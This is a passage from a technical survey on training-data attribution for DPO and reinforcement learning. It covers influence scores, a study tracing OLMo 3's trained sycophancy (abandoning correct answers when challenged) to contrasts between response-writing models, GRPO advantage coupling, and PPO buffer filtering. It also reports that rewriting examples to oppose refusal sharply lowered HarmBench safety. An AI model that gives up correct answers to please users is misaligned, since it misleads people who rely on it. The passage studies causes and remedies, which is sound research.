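Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, often in the opposite direction to the one intended, and other weights gave no consistent pattern. Rewriting examples moved abstention in the intended direction, more than rewriting random examples did. When the researchers recomputed the scores with abstaining responses in place of the originals, the examples that had opposed abstention now supported it.

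They repeated the experiment with refusal of unsafe requests as the target. The table shows scores on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. A higher score means a safer model, and the unmodified model scored 0.841.

| Change to the selected examples | Predicted to promote refusal | Predicted to reduce refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
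| Rewrite to promote refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to oppose refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of examples predicted to promote refusal made the model slightly less safe, and doubling the weight of those predicted to reduce refusal made it slightly safer. Rewriting examples to oppose refusal had by far the largest effect, but rewriting random examples produced about half of that effect. On a second set of harmful requests, rewriting random examples lowered the score almost as much as rewriting the selected ones, to 0.346 compared with 0.334. Rewriting the examples predicted to promote refusal also made the model worse at handling harmless requests that sound unsafe, lowering its score on XSTest, which tests for refusals of such requests, from 0.516 to 0.252.

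These results show that influence scores can identify examples where new training signal is useful, but not that the original responses caused the behaviour. Luo and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that rewriting an example replaces its gradient with a different one, so the effect of rewriting does not test the score's prediction.

Flipping a preference label is a limited form of rewriting, because the only possible replacement for the preferred response is the other response in the pair. Flipping worked in OLMo 2 because the mislabelled pairs already contained a refusal. It would not help if both responses were refusals, and a developer would have to write a new response. Nobody appears to have compared deletion, flipping and rewriting on the same preference pairs.

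### When no small group of pairs is responsible

The pairs behind OLMo 2's behaviour were recognizable once the researchers had found them, but Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, describe a case in its successor, OLMo 3, where the pairs were not recognizable. They asked the 7-billion-parameter model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

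The researchers found no example of this behaviour in the DPO dataset's 260,000 pairs. Only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the user was asking for a legitimate update. A language-model judge classified 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with a stance in the prompt, so the preference labels did not favour agreement in general.

The cause seems to be which models wrote the responses. For 125,000 pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. When given the same challenges, the larger model gave in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. Reversing all their labels lowered the rate to 0.6%, well below what it was before DPO.

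Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of writers. For each pair, they divided how often the writer of the chosen responses gave in by how often the writer of the rejected ones did. The logarithm of this ratio explained 76% of the variance in the trained models' sycophancy. Six other preference losses produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, which suggests that the contrast between the two writers matters more than the chosen text.

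Filtering out the 60,000 pairs with the highest activation-based scores did not reduce sycophancy. Logit-linear selection, which scores a pair by how much a system prompt for sycophancy makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, did little better. Training on its top 25,000 pairs produced at most 3% more sycophancy than training on 25,000 random pairs.

The failed filtering is weaker evidence than it looks. Blank and colleagues computed part of the behaviour difference from the DPO model's activations, a variant that Xiao and Aranguri had found less effective. Adding it to the earlier model produced 19% harmful responses instead of 29%. Blank and colleagues also did not report a gradient-based method. Filtering left 200,000 pairs, and a random 75,000 of the Qwen pairs were enough to reproduce the full effect, so even a good ranking might have failed.

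The random subsets do not prove that the signal is evenly spread either. If 3,000 pairs caused the behaviour, a random 30% of the dataset would contain about 900 of them, which might be enough. Stronger evidence for an even spread is that sycophancy changes predictably when the writers change and the prompts stay the same, and that no selection method found a subset with a much larger effect than a random one.

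When many preference pairs each contribute a little to a behaviour, one problem for influence scores is redundancy. As with near copies of an example, each pair's leave-one-out effect can be close to zero even though the pairs together cause the behaviour.

The other problem is measurement error. Suppose each of 125,000 pairs increases the model's sycophancy by 0.01 units, and each score measures this with an independent error of 0.1. The ranking then reflects only error, so removing the top 30,000 pairs has the same effect as removing 30,000 at random. The sum of the scores is still informative, at 1,250 with an error of about 35. Totals by data source or by the model that wrote the responses could therefore point to a cause that ranking pairs would miss, provided the errors are not all biased in the same direction.

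Before scoring individual pairs, it makes sense to train on each data source separately and on random subsets of different sizes. These inexpensive tests show whether the behaviour comes from one source and how much data it needs. If one source is responsible, the remedy is to change how its pairs are produced. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing writers with similar levels of sycophancy, for instance by having a judge select responses from a large pool of models. Tülu 3, an open model whose DPO data came from such a pool, became slightly less sycophantic during DPO. When the researchers rewrote its data with the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

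The behaviour may start before the preference stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive checkpoints of several open models and found that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning had already produced much of it. Preference training often added little or nothing. The difference from OLMo 3 could come from the benchmarks or from the datasets, as the contrast with Tülu 3 suggests. Before scoring the pairs, it is therefore worth measuring how much preference training changes a behaviour.

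Even when preference data favor agreement, the pairs responsible may be good ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the preferred responses in three human preference datasets were somewhat more validating on average, with many ties and large differences between datasets. The strongest preferences for validation often occurred where the user was right. Removing those pairs could make a model less willing to agree with correct statements.

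## What counts as a training example when the model generates its own data

The retraining tests on preference data all began with a fixed list of pairs, so researchers could delete some and retrain on the rest. In reinforcement learning, deleting a response from one round changes what the policy generates in the next, so researchers have no fixed set of remaining data to retrain on.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) splits an attribution question into three choices: which unit to change, what happens to the data that come after it, and which target to measure. Published methods often differ in these choices but are described in similar language. Two methods can give the same rollout opposite scores without either being wrong, because they estimate different quantities.

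### Units, from prompts to minibatches

| Unit | What removing it means | What training regenerates | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Taking it out of the prompt set before the run | All rollouts from the point where it would first have appeared | Should this prompt be in the dataset? |
| Group of rollouts | Skipping every response to one prompt at one step | Rollouts in later rounds | What did the model learn from this prompt at this point? |
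| Single rollout | Skipping one response and recomputing its siblings' advantages | Rollouts in later rounds | Did this response help or harm? |
| Token or state-action record | Dropping one term from the loss and leaving the response intact | Rollouts in later rounds | Which step of the response mattered? |
| Occurrence | Giving one sample zero weight in one minibatch | Rollouts in later rounds | What did this one use of the sample do? |
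| Preference pair | Retraining the reward model without it | The reward model and the whole reinforcement learning run | Which judgement led to this behaviour? |

A prompt exists before the run, so its leave-one-out effect has nearly the same meaning as in supervised learning. A developer can also reuse or remove a prompt in the next run, whereas the rollouts from one run will not recur in another. A prompt used five times in training produces five groups of responses, each from a different policy. A method that scores prompts has to summarize all of these uses in one number.

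One could estimate a single rollout's influence by skipping it or by replacing it with another sample from the same policy. Skipping compares the response with no response, whereas replacing compares it with what the policy typically writes for that prompt. A mediocre response could look useful under the first comparison even if it adds nothing over a typical response. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) takes the skipping approach, using influence estimates to filter whole episodes out of PPO's buffer.

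Hu and colleagues use the smallest unit in PPO's data, the record of one action. It holds the state, the action, the reward, the action's log-probability under the policy that took it, the value estimate and the advantage. The policy chose each token based on the earlier ones, so we can't remove a token from the middle of a response and keep the rest as it was. Removing a record therefore only drops its term from the loss. The token stays in the response and still affects the reward for the whole response.

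GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but it gives tokens in shorter responses more weight. As the formula in *DAPO* (2025) shows, GRPO averages the loss within each response before averaging across responses, so a token in a 100-token response has four times the weight of one in a 400-token response. If the advantages stay constant, the first-order scores of a response's tokens add up to the response's score.

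PPO usually trains on its buffer more than once, so one record is used in several updates. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats each use as a separate unit, defined by the record and the minibatch that contains it. This matters because a record can have a large effect the first time it is used and none the last time, when clipping may have set its gradient to zero.

### Replaying the later data or collecting it again

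After removing a unit, one can either train the changed learner on the data that the original run collected, which Rege calls replay, or let it collect new data, which Rege calls recollection. The two are the same in supervised learning on a fixed dataset.

A slot machine with two arms shows the difference. Arm 1 always pays 1 and arm 0 pays nothing. The learner picks arm 1 with probability $\theta$, which starts at 0.5. Under the update rule that Rege uses, each pull of arm 1 adds $\eta/\theta$ to the log-odds of picking it again, and a pull of arm 0 changes nothing because it pays nothing. If $\eta=0.5$ and the learner happens to pull arm 1 in each of the first two rounds, $\theta$ rises from 0.5 to 0.731 and then to 0.843.

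Replay measures how much the first update contributed to the final value of $\theta$ by removing that update and keeping the second pull. The learner then enters round 2 at 0.5 and finishes at 0.731, so the first update raised the target by 0.112.

Recollection lets the learner pull again in round 2. The first update raises its probability of picking arm 1 from 0.5 to 0.731 and the expected final value from 0.616 to 0.813. The average effect on the target is an increase of 0.198, nearly twice the replay figure. Part of the gap between the two figures comes from averaging over both possible second pulls, which alone would bring the replay figure to 0.144. The remaining 0.053 arises because the first success made a second one more likely.

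Rege proves that the replay and recollection effects can have opposite signs in a two-round bandit. The gap between them shrinks with the square of the learning rate when the learning rate is small and the policy is not close to certain about any action. Replay is the natural quantity for someone who has the logs of a finished run. Someone deciding whether to filter rollouts during a live run needs recollection, because the filtered policy will generate its own data.

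### One removal, many possible runs

Collecting the data again can give a different result each time, because the policy samples its responses at random. The bandit effect of 0.198 is the difference between two averages, about 0.813 and 0.616, and no individual run ends at either value.

Supervised training has some randomness too, in the initial parameters and the order of the data. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as one draw from a distribution over models and define influence as a change in that distribution. The change can be measured by the mean, the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a small regression task, removing one example moved the average prediction most, but removing a different example changed the distribution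 most. The second removal moved the average only modestly but made the predictions much more spread out.

Reinforcement learning can produce the same pattern. Suppose a rollout contains the first success on a hard task, and removing that rollout lowers the chance that a run ever learns the task from 90% to 60%. Average success might fall by 30 points, but a researcher who retrains once will probably see either no effect or a very large one, because each run either learns the task or does not.

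*MAGIC* (2025) instead fixes the randomness, on the grounds that people often want to understand one specific model. With a fixed dataset, the model's outputs then vary only with the weights on the data. Fixing the random seed achieves less in reinforcement learning. Removing a rollout slightly changes the policy's probabilities, so the same random number eventually selects a different token. This changes the rest of that response, which changes the update and then the later rollouts. A rerun with the original seed is therefore still only one random sample of how training could have gone without the removed rollout.

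Measuring a small effect this way takes many runs. If the target varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points and removing the unit shifts its mean by 0.5 points, it takes about 128 runs with the unit and 128 without it for the difference to reach two standard errors. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) reports that, with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, results for individual rollouts changed with the random seed and with the draw of generated responses.

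An attribution also requires choosing how much of the original run to keep. Keeping all of it gives replay. Keeping only the part before the removed rollout isolates that rollout's effect and averages over what might have followed. A prompt or preference pair usually has no shared history to keep, so the average covers entire runs.

### GRPO rollouts share their gradient

In GRPO, removing one response changes the advantages of the others even before any new data arrive. In the earlier example, one of the four responses to a prompt succeeds. With the standard deviation defined as the square root of the average squared deviation, as in *ViRA* (2026), the advantages are as follows.

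| Responses in the group | Rewards | Advantage of the success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Without one failure | 1, 0, 0 | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| Without the success | 0, 0, 0 | – | 0 |

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of response $i$, averaged over its tokens. Before clipping has any effect, the group moves the policy in the direction

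$$\tfrac14\,(1.73\,g_1-0.58\,g_2-0.58\,g_3-0.58\,g_4).$$

Suppose the three failures make the same mistake, so that $g_2$, $g_3$ and $g_4$ are equal. The push away from that mistake has a total weight of $3\times0.58/4=0.43$. The standard formula, which removes one failure and keeps the other advantages constant, predicts that the weight falls by a third, to 0.29. Recomputing the advantages for the three remaining responses gives $2\times0.71/3=0.47$, an increase, so the standard formula gets the direction of the effect wrong. If the loss still divides by four after the removal, the weight falls to 0.35, a drop about half as large as predicted.

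Even without division by the standard deviation, removing one response can change the advantages of the others. *ViRA* gives the definitions of two variants that omit this division, Dr. GRPO and RLOO. In Dr. GRPO, removing a failure changes the success's advantage from 0.75 to 0.67 and each remaining failure's from −0.25 to −0.33. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other responses, so the success keeps an advantage of 1, but each remaining failure goes from −0.33 to −0.5.

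*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows where the coupling comes from. When the baseline is the mean reward of the other responses, the gradient is a U-statistic, an average over pairs of responses. Collecting the two terms for each pair gives

$$\frac{1}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i<j}(r_i-r_j)(g_i-g_j).$$

The vector $g_i-g_j$ has the same form as the direction of a DPO pair in which response $i$ is the chosen one. A GRPO group therefore works much like a small set of preference pairs labelled by the scoring rule, each with a weight equal to its gap in reward. The four responses in the example form six pairs, but only the three that include the success have a gap in reward. Removing a failure eliminates one of those three pairs, while removing the success eliminates them all.

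Whole groups do not have this problem, because each group has its own term in the loss. Removing a single response means recomputing the advantages in its group, but this adds very little computation. Once a researcher has the inner product of each $g_i$ with the gradient of the target, the effect of removing a response on that update is the difference between the sum of these products weighted by the original advantages and the sum weighted by the recomputed ones.

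### From a preference pair to the policy

When a reward model supplies the rewards, preference pairs influence the policy through the reward model. Min and colleagues measured how a pair changes the reward model's loss on validation pairs, but developers usually care more about how the policy behaves after training against that reward model.

In one idealized case, the second half of this chain has an exact formula. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

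$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The policy that maximizes this is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

with $Z(x)$ the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a short proof, which also shows that any other policy $q$ falls short of the maximum by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^*)$.

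Now change the reward by a small amount $\delta r$. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

$$\delta\log\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac1\beta\Big(\delta r(x,y)-\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\delta r]\Big),$$

where the average comes from the change in $Z(x)$. Let $f(y)$ be a number that describes a response, such as its length. Multiplying both sides by $\pi^*(y\mid x)f(y)$ and summing over responses gives the change in the expected behaviour:

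$$\delta\,\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[f]=\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(f,\delta r).$$

For example, suppose the policy is equally likely to write a response of 100 tokens and one of 300 tokens, $\beta$ is 0.1, and including a certain preference pair raises the reward of the long response by 0.02 relative to the short one. Each length differs from the mean length by 100 tokens, and each change in reward differs from the mean change by 0.01. The covariance is therefore $100\times0.01=1$, and dividing by $\beta$ gives an estimated rise of 10 tokens in expected length. Recomputing the probabilities gives the exact rise, which is 9.97 tokens.

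The effect depends on how often the policy writes each response. If it wrote the long response 99% of the time, the same pair would add only 0.4 tokens. A smaller $\beta$ makes the policy more sensitive to the reward, but it also makes the first-order estimate less accurate. At $\beta=0.01$, the estimated rise is 100 tokens and the exact rise is 76.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses a related covariance to describe the entire shift from the reference policy to the optimal policy, with the exponentiated reward in place of $\delta r$. Its $\beta$ is the inverse of the one here, so a larger $\beta$ in that paper means stronger optimization.

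To reach the preference pair, substitute the change that the influence function predicts for the reward model. Let $\phi$ be the reward model's parameters, and let $D$, $d$, $H$ and $n$ keep their meanings from the influence formula for a preference pair. The influence score of the pair on the policy's expected behaviour is then

$$I(z)=\frac{1-\sigma(D)}{n\beta}\;\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}\big(f(y),\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\big)^\top H^{-1}d,$$

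averaged over prompts. This is the earlier formula for a reward model with a different target gradient. Instead of the gradient of a validation loss, it uses the covariance between the behaviour and the reward gradient, which a researcher can estimate from a sample of the policy's own responses.

Real PPO runs stop short of this optimum because they take a limited number of clipped steps on a limited number of rollouts, so *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the exponential formula as an idealized form of KL-regularized reinforcement learning. A policy can also be closer to the optimum in its objective than in its behaviour. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write the 100-token and 300-token responses, the long one earns 0.1 more reward, and $\beta$ is again 0.1. The optimal policy writes the long response 73% of the time. A run that stops at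 60% has achieved two thirds of the possible gain in the objective but only 43% of the shift in length. The covariance formula is therefore better suited to predicting whether a pair pushes a behaviour up or down than to predicting the size of the change.

### Scoring pairs against the reward model

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li et al., 2024) was an early attempt to attribute the effects of this pipeline to preference pairs. The researchers fine-tuned three Pythia models (1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters) and Llama-7B on about 100,000 examples from Anthropic-HH. They then ran PPO and DPO separately on each fine-tuned model, and tested the models before and after each stage on toxicity, stereotypical bias, ethics, truthfulness and privacy.

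Before training, the models failed to recognize 56.8% of immoral actions. Training reduced this share to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO. Agreement with stereotyped statements rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8, mostly during supervised fine-tuning. Leakage of private information also increased, mainly because of PPO and DPO.

The researchers used DataInf to estimate which training examples caused these changes. They considered direct attribution to a PPO policy impossible, so they scored the pairs against the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss. Each evaluation pair consisted of the language model's outputs before and after the training stage. DataInf suits LoRA, but the researchers had trained all the weights, so they approximated each layer's weight changes with a rank-4 matrix.

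To compare stages, they turned the influence scores $I(z_i)$ into a single contribution score:

$$\bar I=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{I(z_i)}{\max_j|I(z_j)|}.$$

The target is a loss, so the minus sign makes the score positive when the average pair lowered that loss. The score lies between −1 and 1. For supervised fine-tuning of the largest Pythia model, the score on truthfulness was 0.021. The researchers attribute such low values to a few examples having most of the influence.

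Dividing by the largest score makes stages hard to compare. If one outlier in a stage becomes ten times as influential and the other 99,999 examples stay the same, the stage's contribution score can fall by almost 90% even though total influence has risen. The scores were also generally larger for the smaller models, which Li and colleagues attribute mainly to the lower parameter counts.

The reward model is a reasonable substitute for the policy when only two responses matter. If the policy writes one of them with probability $p$, the covariance formula reduces to

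$$\delta\,\mathbb E[f]=\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,(f_1-f_2)(\delta r_1-\delta r_2).$$

In that case, a pair that raises the reward margin of the first response over the second always moves the policy towards the first. But the factor $p(1-p)$ varies between prompts and does not appear in the reward model's loss.

With three possible responses, the substitute can give the wrong sign for the effect. Suppose the policy is equally likely to write 100, 300 or 500 tokens, and a preference pair raises the reward of the 300-token response by 0.02 and lowers that of the 500-token response by 0.02. A test that compares only the 100-token and 300-token responses shows a stronger preference for longer responses, but at $\beta=0.1$ the policy's expected length falls by 13 tokens.

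The substitution also ignores how far PPO moved the policy. Li and colleagues used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-8}$ for the two largest models, so PPO is unlikely to have come close to the optimum. All four policies trained against the same public reward model, built on GPT-J-6B, which ranked 69% of held-out pairs correctly. The scores therefore measure what this reward model learned from a pair and leave out any differences in how the four policies responded to it.

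Li and colleagues say that the agreement between their contribution scores and the benchmark changes supports the method. This is weak support, because they built the evaluation pairs from those same changes, and the examples a model trained on would probably favor its later outputs. They also show individual harmful examples whose scores mostly match intuition, but they chose these examples using human judgement. They did not test the whole chain by removing high-scoring pairs, retraining the reward model and running PPO again.

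Later work connects the two stages mathematically, but for purposes other than attribution. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) treats preference-based reinforcement learning as two nested problems. The inner one trains a policy for a given reward model, and the outer one adjusts the reward model to fit preferences over that policy's behaviour. Solving the outer problem with gradients requires calculating how the trained policy changes with the reward model's parameters, which attribution also requires. The study uses this calculation to train the reward model and tests the method on standard control tasks, with 500 pairs labelled by a program that has access to the true reward.

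*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) uses an influence function for preference pairs in training where the policy's responses become new comparisons for the reward model. The function measures how a comparison would shift the reward model, and this adds a term to the policy gradient for the policy's effect on its own future rewards. Preference pairs in such a loop are not fixed before training, so removing an early pair changes the reward model, then the policy, and then the responses that annotators compare next. There appears to be no published test that traces the influence of individual pairs through to a language model's policy and checks the influence scores by retraining both the reward model and the policy.

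### What a run has to record

None of these effects can be estimated later if the run discards the necessary data. Each unit needs different records.

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Preference pairs with their sources, and the trained reward model | Scoring pairs against the reward model or through it to the policy |
| Prompts with stable identifiers, their order, and the rule that selected them | Removing a prompt and running again |
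| Every response with its rewards, group, advantages and sampling log-probabilities | Scoring rollouts and tokens, and recomputing GRPO advantages |
| The contents of each minibatch, the learning rate and the clipping settings | Scoring occurrences and replaying updates |
| Checkpoints of the policy and any value model, with the optimizer's state | Computing gradients at the parameters that the run actually used |
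| Random seeds and software versions | Repeating the original run as closely as the hardware allows |

The responses should include any that a filter rejected before training, because a GRPO advantage may depend on them. Without them, a prompt that produced only failures would seem never to have appeared.

Checkpoints take up most of the storage. A run of 1,000 steps, with 1,000 responses of 2,000 tokens at each step, produces 2 billion tokens. At 4 bytes for each token and 4 for its log-probability, the responses fit in 16 gigabytes. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one checkpoint takes 70 gigabytes: 14 for the 16-bit weights and 56 for Adam's two running averages at 32 bits. Saving a checkpoint at every step would take 70 terabytes, while saving one every fifty steps takes 1.4 terabytes. If the minibatches are also saved, a researcher can recompute the parameters at the steps in between,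 apart from small numerical differences. The calculation Liu and colleagues propose in *RL-IF* needs these intermediate parameters because it follows an occurrence through every later update.

Complete logs may not be enough to estimate the effect of re-collecting the data without new runs. Rege proves that logged data determine this effect under three conditions: the learner influences later data only through its actions, the researcher knows the update rule and the probability of every action, and the changed policy does nothing that the original policy could never have done. The estimate reweights each logged continuation of the run by how much more or less likely the changed policy would have been to produce it. For a language model, that weight is a product over every token generated after the removal, and one run supplies only one continuation, so the estimate would be extremely noisy.

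The conditions fail if the learner affects the data in some other, unknown way. For example, a curriculum might choose prompts by the policy's recent success rate, so the selection rule should be logged.

Open releases make some of these attributions easier than others. Researchers could trace harmful compliance in OLMo 2 and sycophancy in OLMo 3 because they had the preference pairs and the models from before DPO. For reinforcement learning, public code and prompts, such as those for the open-source system in *DAPO*, let others start a new run and measure the effect of removing a prompt. But a new run produces different responses, so identifying which responses shaped the released model requires the original rollouts and checkpoints.

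## Scoring rollouts within one round of training

Removing a rollout changes the data in every later round of training, but the data do not change during a round. Hu and colleagues therefore treat each round's buffer of rollouts as a small fixed dataset and score each record by how it contributed to the change in the parameters over that round. These scores do not include a record's effect on the rollouts in later rounds.

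### Two targets for one round

The method applies TracIn to the updates of one round. The score of record $z_i$, which holds one action and its advantage, is

$$I(z_i)=\sum_{j:\,z_i\in B_j}\nabla f(\theta_j)\cdot\nabla L(\theta_j,z_i),$$

where $\theta_j$ stands for the parameters at update $j$ of the round, $B_j$ for the minibatch, and $L$ for the clipped PPO objective on one record. PPO maximizes this objective, so the formula has no minus sign. In most of the experiments, the buffer holds 2,048 records and PPO goes through it ten times in minibatches of 64, which makes 320 updates and ten terms for each record.

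One of the two targets is the log-probability of an action:

$$f^{\text{action}}(\theta)=\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

It suits questions about a specific behaviour, such as why a driving policy learned to slow down behind another car.

The other target stands in for the expected return, the total reward that the policy earns on average. The return itself is an awkward target because the policy determines which states occur, so there is no fixed validation set, and total reward varies a lot between episodes. Hu and colleagues use the surrogate

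$$f^{\text{return}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\hat A(s,a)\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big],$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy at the start of the round. The expectation is an average over the buffer, so the same records serve as training data and validation data, and scoring needs no extra rollouts.

At the start of a round, the gradient of this surrogate is the usual policy-gradient estimate of how the return changes with the parameters. The surrogate tracks the return less accurately as the policy changes. For example, as the probability of an action with a negative advantage approaches zero, its log-probability falls without limit and $f^{\text{return}}$ rises without limit, while the real return may hardly change. The surrogate is therefore useful only near the starting policy, and PPO's clipping is meant to keep the updated policy close to it.

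For language models, the unit becomes a prompt with its whole response, and the target becomes

$$f^{\text{seq}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\hat A_{\text{last}}(x,y)\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

with $\hat A_{\text{last}}$ the advantage at the response's last token. In the setup that Hu and colleagues study, a reward model scores the finished response, and every token also incurs a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Taking the advantage from the last token puts the emphasis on the reward model's score. As in DPO, long responses would carry more weight in this target than short ones, but in this experiment every response had 30 tokens.

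### What the one-checkpoint shortcut computes

The full sum requires gradients at every update, so it is available only after the round ends. Hu and colleagues instead compute all scores at the round's starting parameters, which lets them filter a buffer before training on it. They also use the ghost dot product, which computes the inner products without storing a separate gradient for each record.

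The score then has a simple form. The gradient of the PPO ratio is $\nabla\rho=\rho\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. At the start of the round the policy has not moved, so $\rho=1$ for every record and clipping has no effect. Leaving aside the value and entropy terms of the loss, the gradient of the objective on record $i$ is

$$u_i=\hat A_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i).$$

The gradient of $f^{\text{return}}$ is the average of these same vectors over the $n$ records of the buffer:

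$$\nabla f^{\text{return}}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n u_j=\bar u,\qquad\text{so}\qquad I(z_i)=\bar u\cdot u_i.$$

The score measures how far a record's gradient agrees with the average gradient of its own buffer. Take a buffer of three records, with an average gradient of $(0.67,\ 0.5)$:

| Gradient of the record | Score |
|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1.33 |
| (1, 1) | 1.17 |
| (−1, 0.5) | −0.42 |

The filter would drop the record with gradient $(-1, 0.5)$, and the average of the other two is $(1.5,\ 0.5)$. The update now points in a somewhat different direction and is nearly twice as long.

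The average of the scores is $\bar u\cdot\bar u$, which is 0.69 here and can never be negative. The buffer as a whole therefore always looks helpful by this measure, even in a round that makes the policy worse. A record with a large gradient also tends to get a score far from zero whatever its content, which makes the highest and lowest scores harder to interpret.

With $f^{\text{seq}}$, the shortcut does not exactly measure agreement with the buffer's own average, because the two sides of the inner product use different weights. The target weights the whole response by its last advantage, while the training gradient weights each token by its own advantage.

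### Whether the filter discards rare but correct records

A filter that favors records that agree with the majority could discard the first record of a better strategy. Suppose 99 records have the gradient $(1,0)$ and the new strategy's record has $(-1,3)$. The average is $(0.98,\ 0.03)$, so the new record scores $-0.98+0.09=-0.89$ and the filter drops it. With only nine ordinary records, the average would be $(0.8,\ 0.3)$ and the new record would score $+0.1$, because its own gradient makes up a tenth of the average.

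A rare record can still be kept. If its gradient is perpendicular to all the others, its score is positive because only its own contribution to the average counts. A rare success can even dominate the average when the other advantages are close to zero, as they may be early in training on a task that gives a reward only at the goal. The risk of dropping a rare success is greatest when a common, mediocre strategy also earns reward and moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

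Hu and colleagues address a related worry, that the target relies on the same unreliable advantages it is meant to help identify. They argue that the aggregate signal is fairly robust even if individual records are noisy. The surrogate closely matches PPO's own objective, so if training on a buffer improves the policy, the buffer's average gradient must point in a useful direction. Removing the records whose gradients oppose it should then improve the policy further.

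This argument works well for random errors, which largely cancel in an average over 2,048 records. It does not cover errors that many records share, such as when the value model is wrong about a whole region of states. It also does not protect the newly discovered solution in the example, whose advantage is correct. Finally, the argument depends on PPO making progress. In round 9 of one experiment, a driving task, ordinary PPO made the policy worse, and removing the negatively scored records lowered the return further.

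### Wrong advantages and three phases of learning

Hu and colleagues first used the return scores to look for what hinders learning. In FrozenLake, an agent must cross a four-by-four grid to a goal without falling into holes. Many of the lowest-scoring records there were bad moves with a positive advantage or good moves with a negative one. In MiniGrid, where the agent sees only part of a larger grid, the lowest-scoring records included turns away from the goal with a positive advantage.

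To check this on FrozenLake, the researchers estimated the true advantage of each action by averaging over many trajectories. Among the lowest-scoring records, the recorded advantage often had the opposite sign to this estimate, and the errors were large. Across the buffer, records with lower influence scores also tended to have a lower product of recorded and estimated advantage.

The formula explains much of this result. FrozenLake has at most 64 combinations of position and move, so each appears about 32 times in an average buffer. Records of the same move from the same position have the same $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which gives

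$$I(z_i)=\hat A_i\;\big(\bar u\cdot\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big).$$

The factor in brackets is the same for all of these records, so if their advantages differ in sign, some of the records must score negatively. If the average gradient points in the right direction, those are the records whose advantages have the wrong sign. On a grid this small, scoring a record is close to checking its advantage against the consensus of similar records.

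In larger tasks, using the gradient appears to improve on simpler rules. The researchers tried dropping records without computing influence scores, whenever the recorded advantage and the average from the buffer had opposite signs. This worked about as well as influence scores on FrozenLake but did worse than ordinary PPO on MiniGrid, perhaps because few situations there recur often enough for a reliable average. Another rule, sampling records more often when the value model's prediction error was large, nearly matched influence scores on FrozenLake but slowed learning on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task.

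With the action target, the same method gives a history of how one behaviour formed. Hu and colleagues followed a driving policy in a simulator called Highway as it learned to slow down when close behind another car. They describe three phases:

1. Early on, the highest-scoring records pair slowing down with a positive advantage, or another action with a negative one, in almost any traffic situation.
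2. Later, the highest-scoring records have the same pairing but come mostly from situations in which the car is close behind another.
3. Near convergence, most scores are close to zero and the top records show little pattern beyond the original pairing.

A measure of roughness tracks the change. It links records whose situations are similar, according to the fully trained network, and averages the squared difference between their scores:

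$$\text{roughness}=\frac1W\sum_{\text{pairs }(i,k)}w_{ik}\,(q_i-q_k)^2.$$

Here $w_{ik}$ is the similarity between records $i$ and $k$, $W$ is the sum of these similarities, and $q_i$ is record $i$'s score divided by the largest score in its round. On both Highway and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed arm, roughness was high in the first phase, fell sharply in the second and then stayed low.

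The phases are a plausible account of generalization. A network that cannot yet distinguish traffic situations will apply what it learns from one to all of them. But dividing by the largest score weakens the roughness evidence, because a single extreme record makes all the other normalized scores small. This lowers roughness even if similar records do not have similar scores. Repeating the calculation with the scores shuffled among records would distinguish between the two explanations.

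### Filtering the buffer in every round

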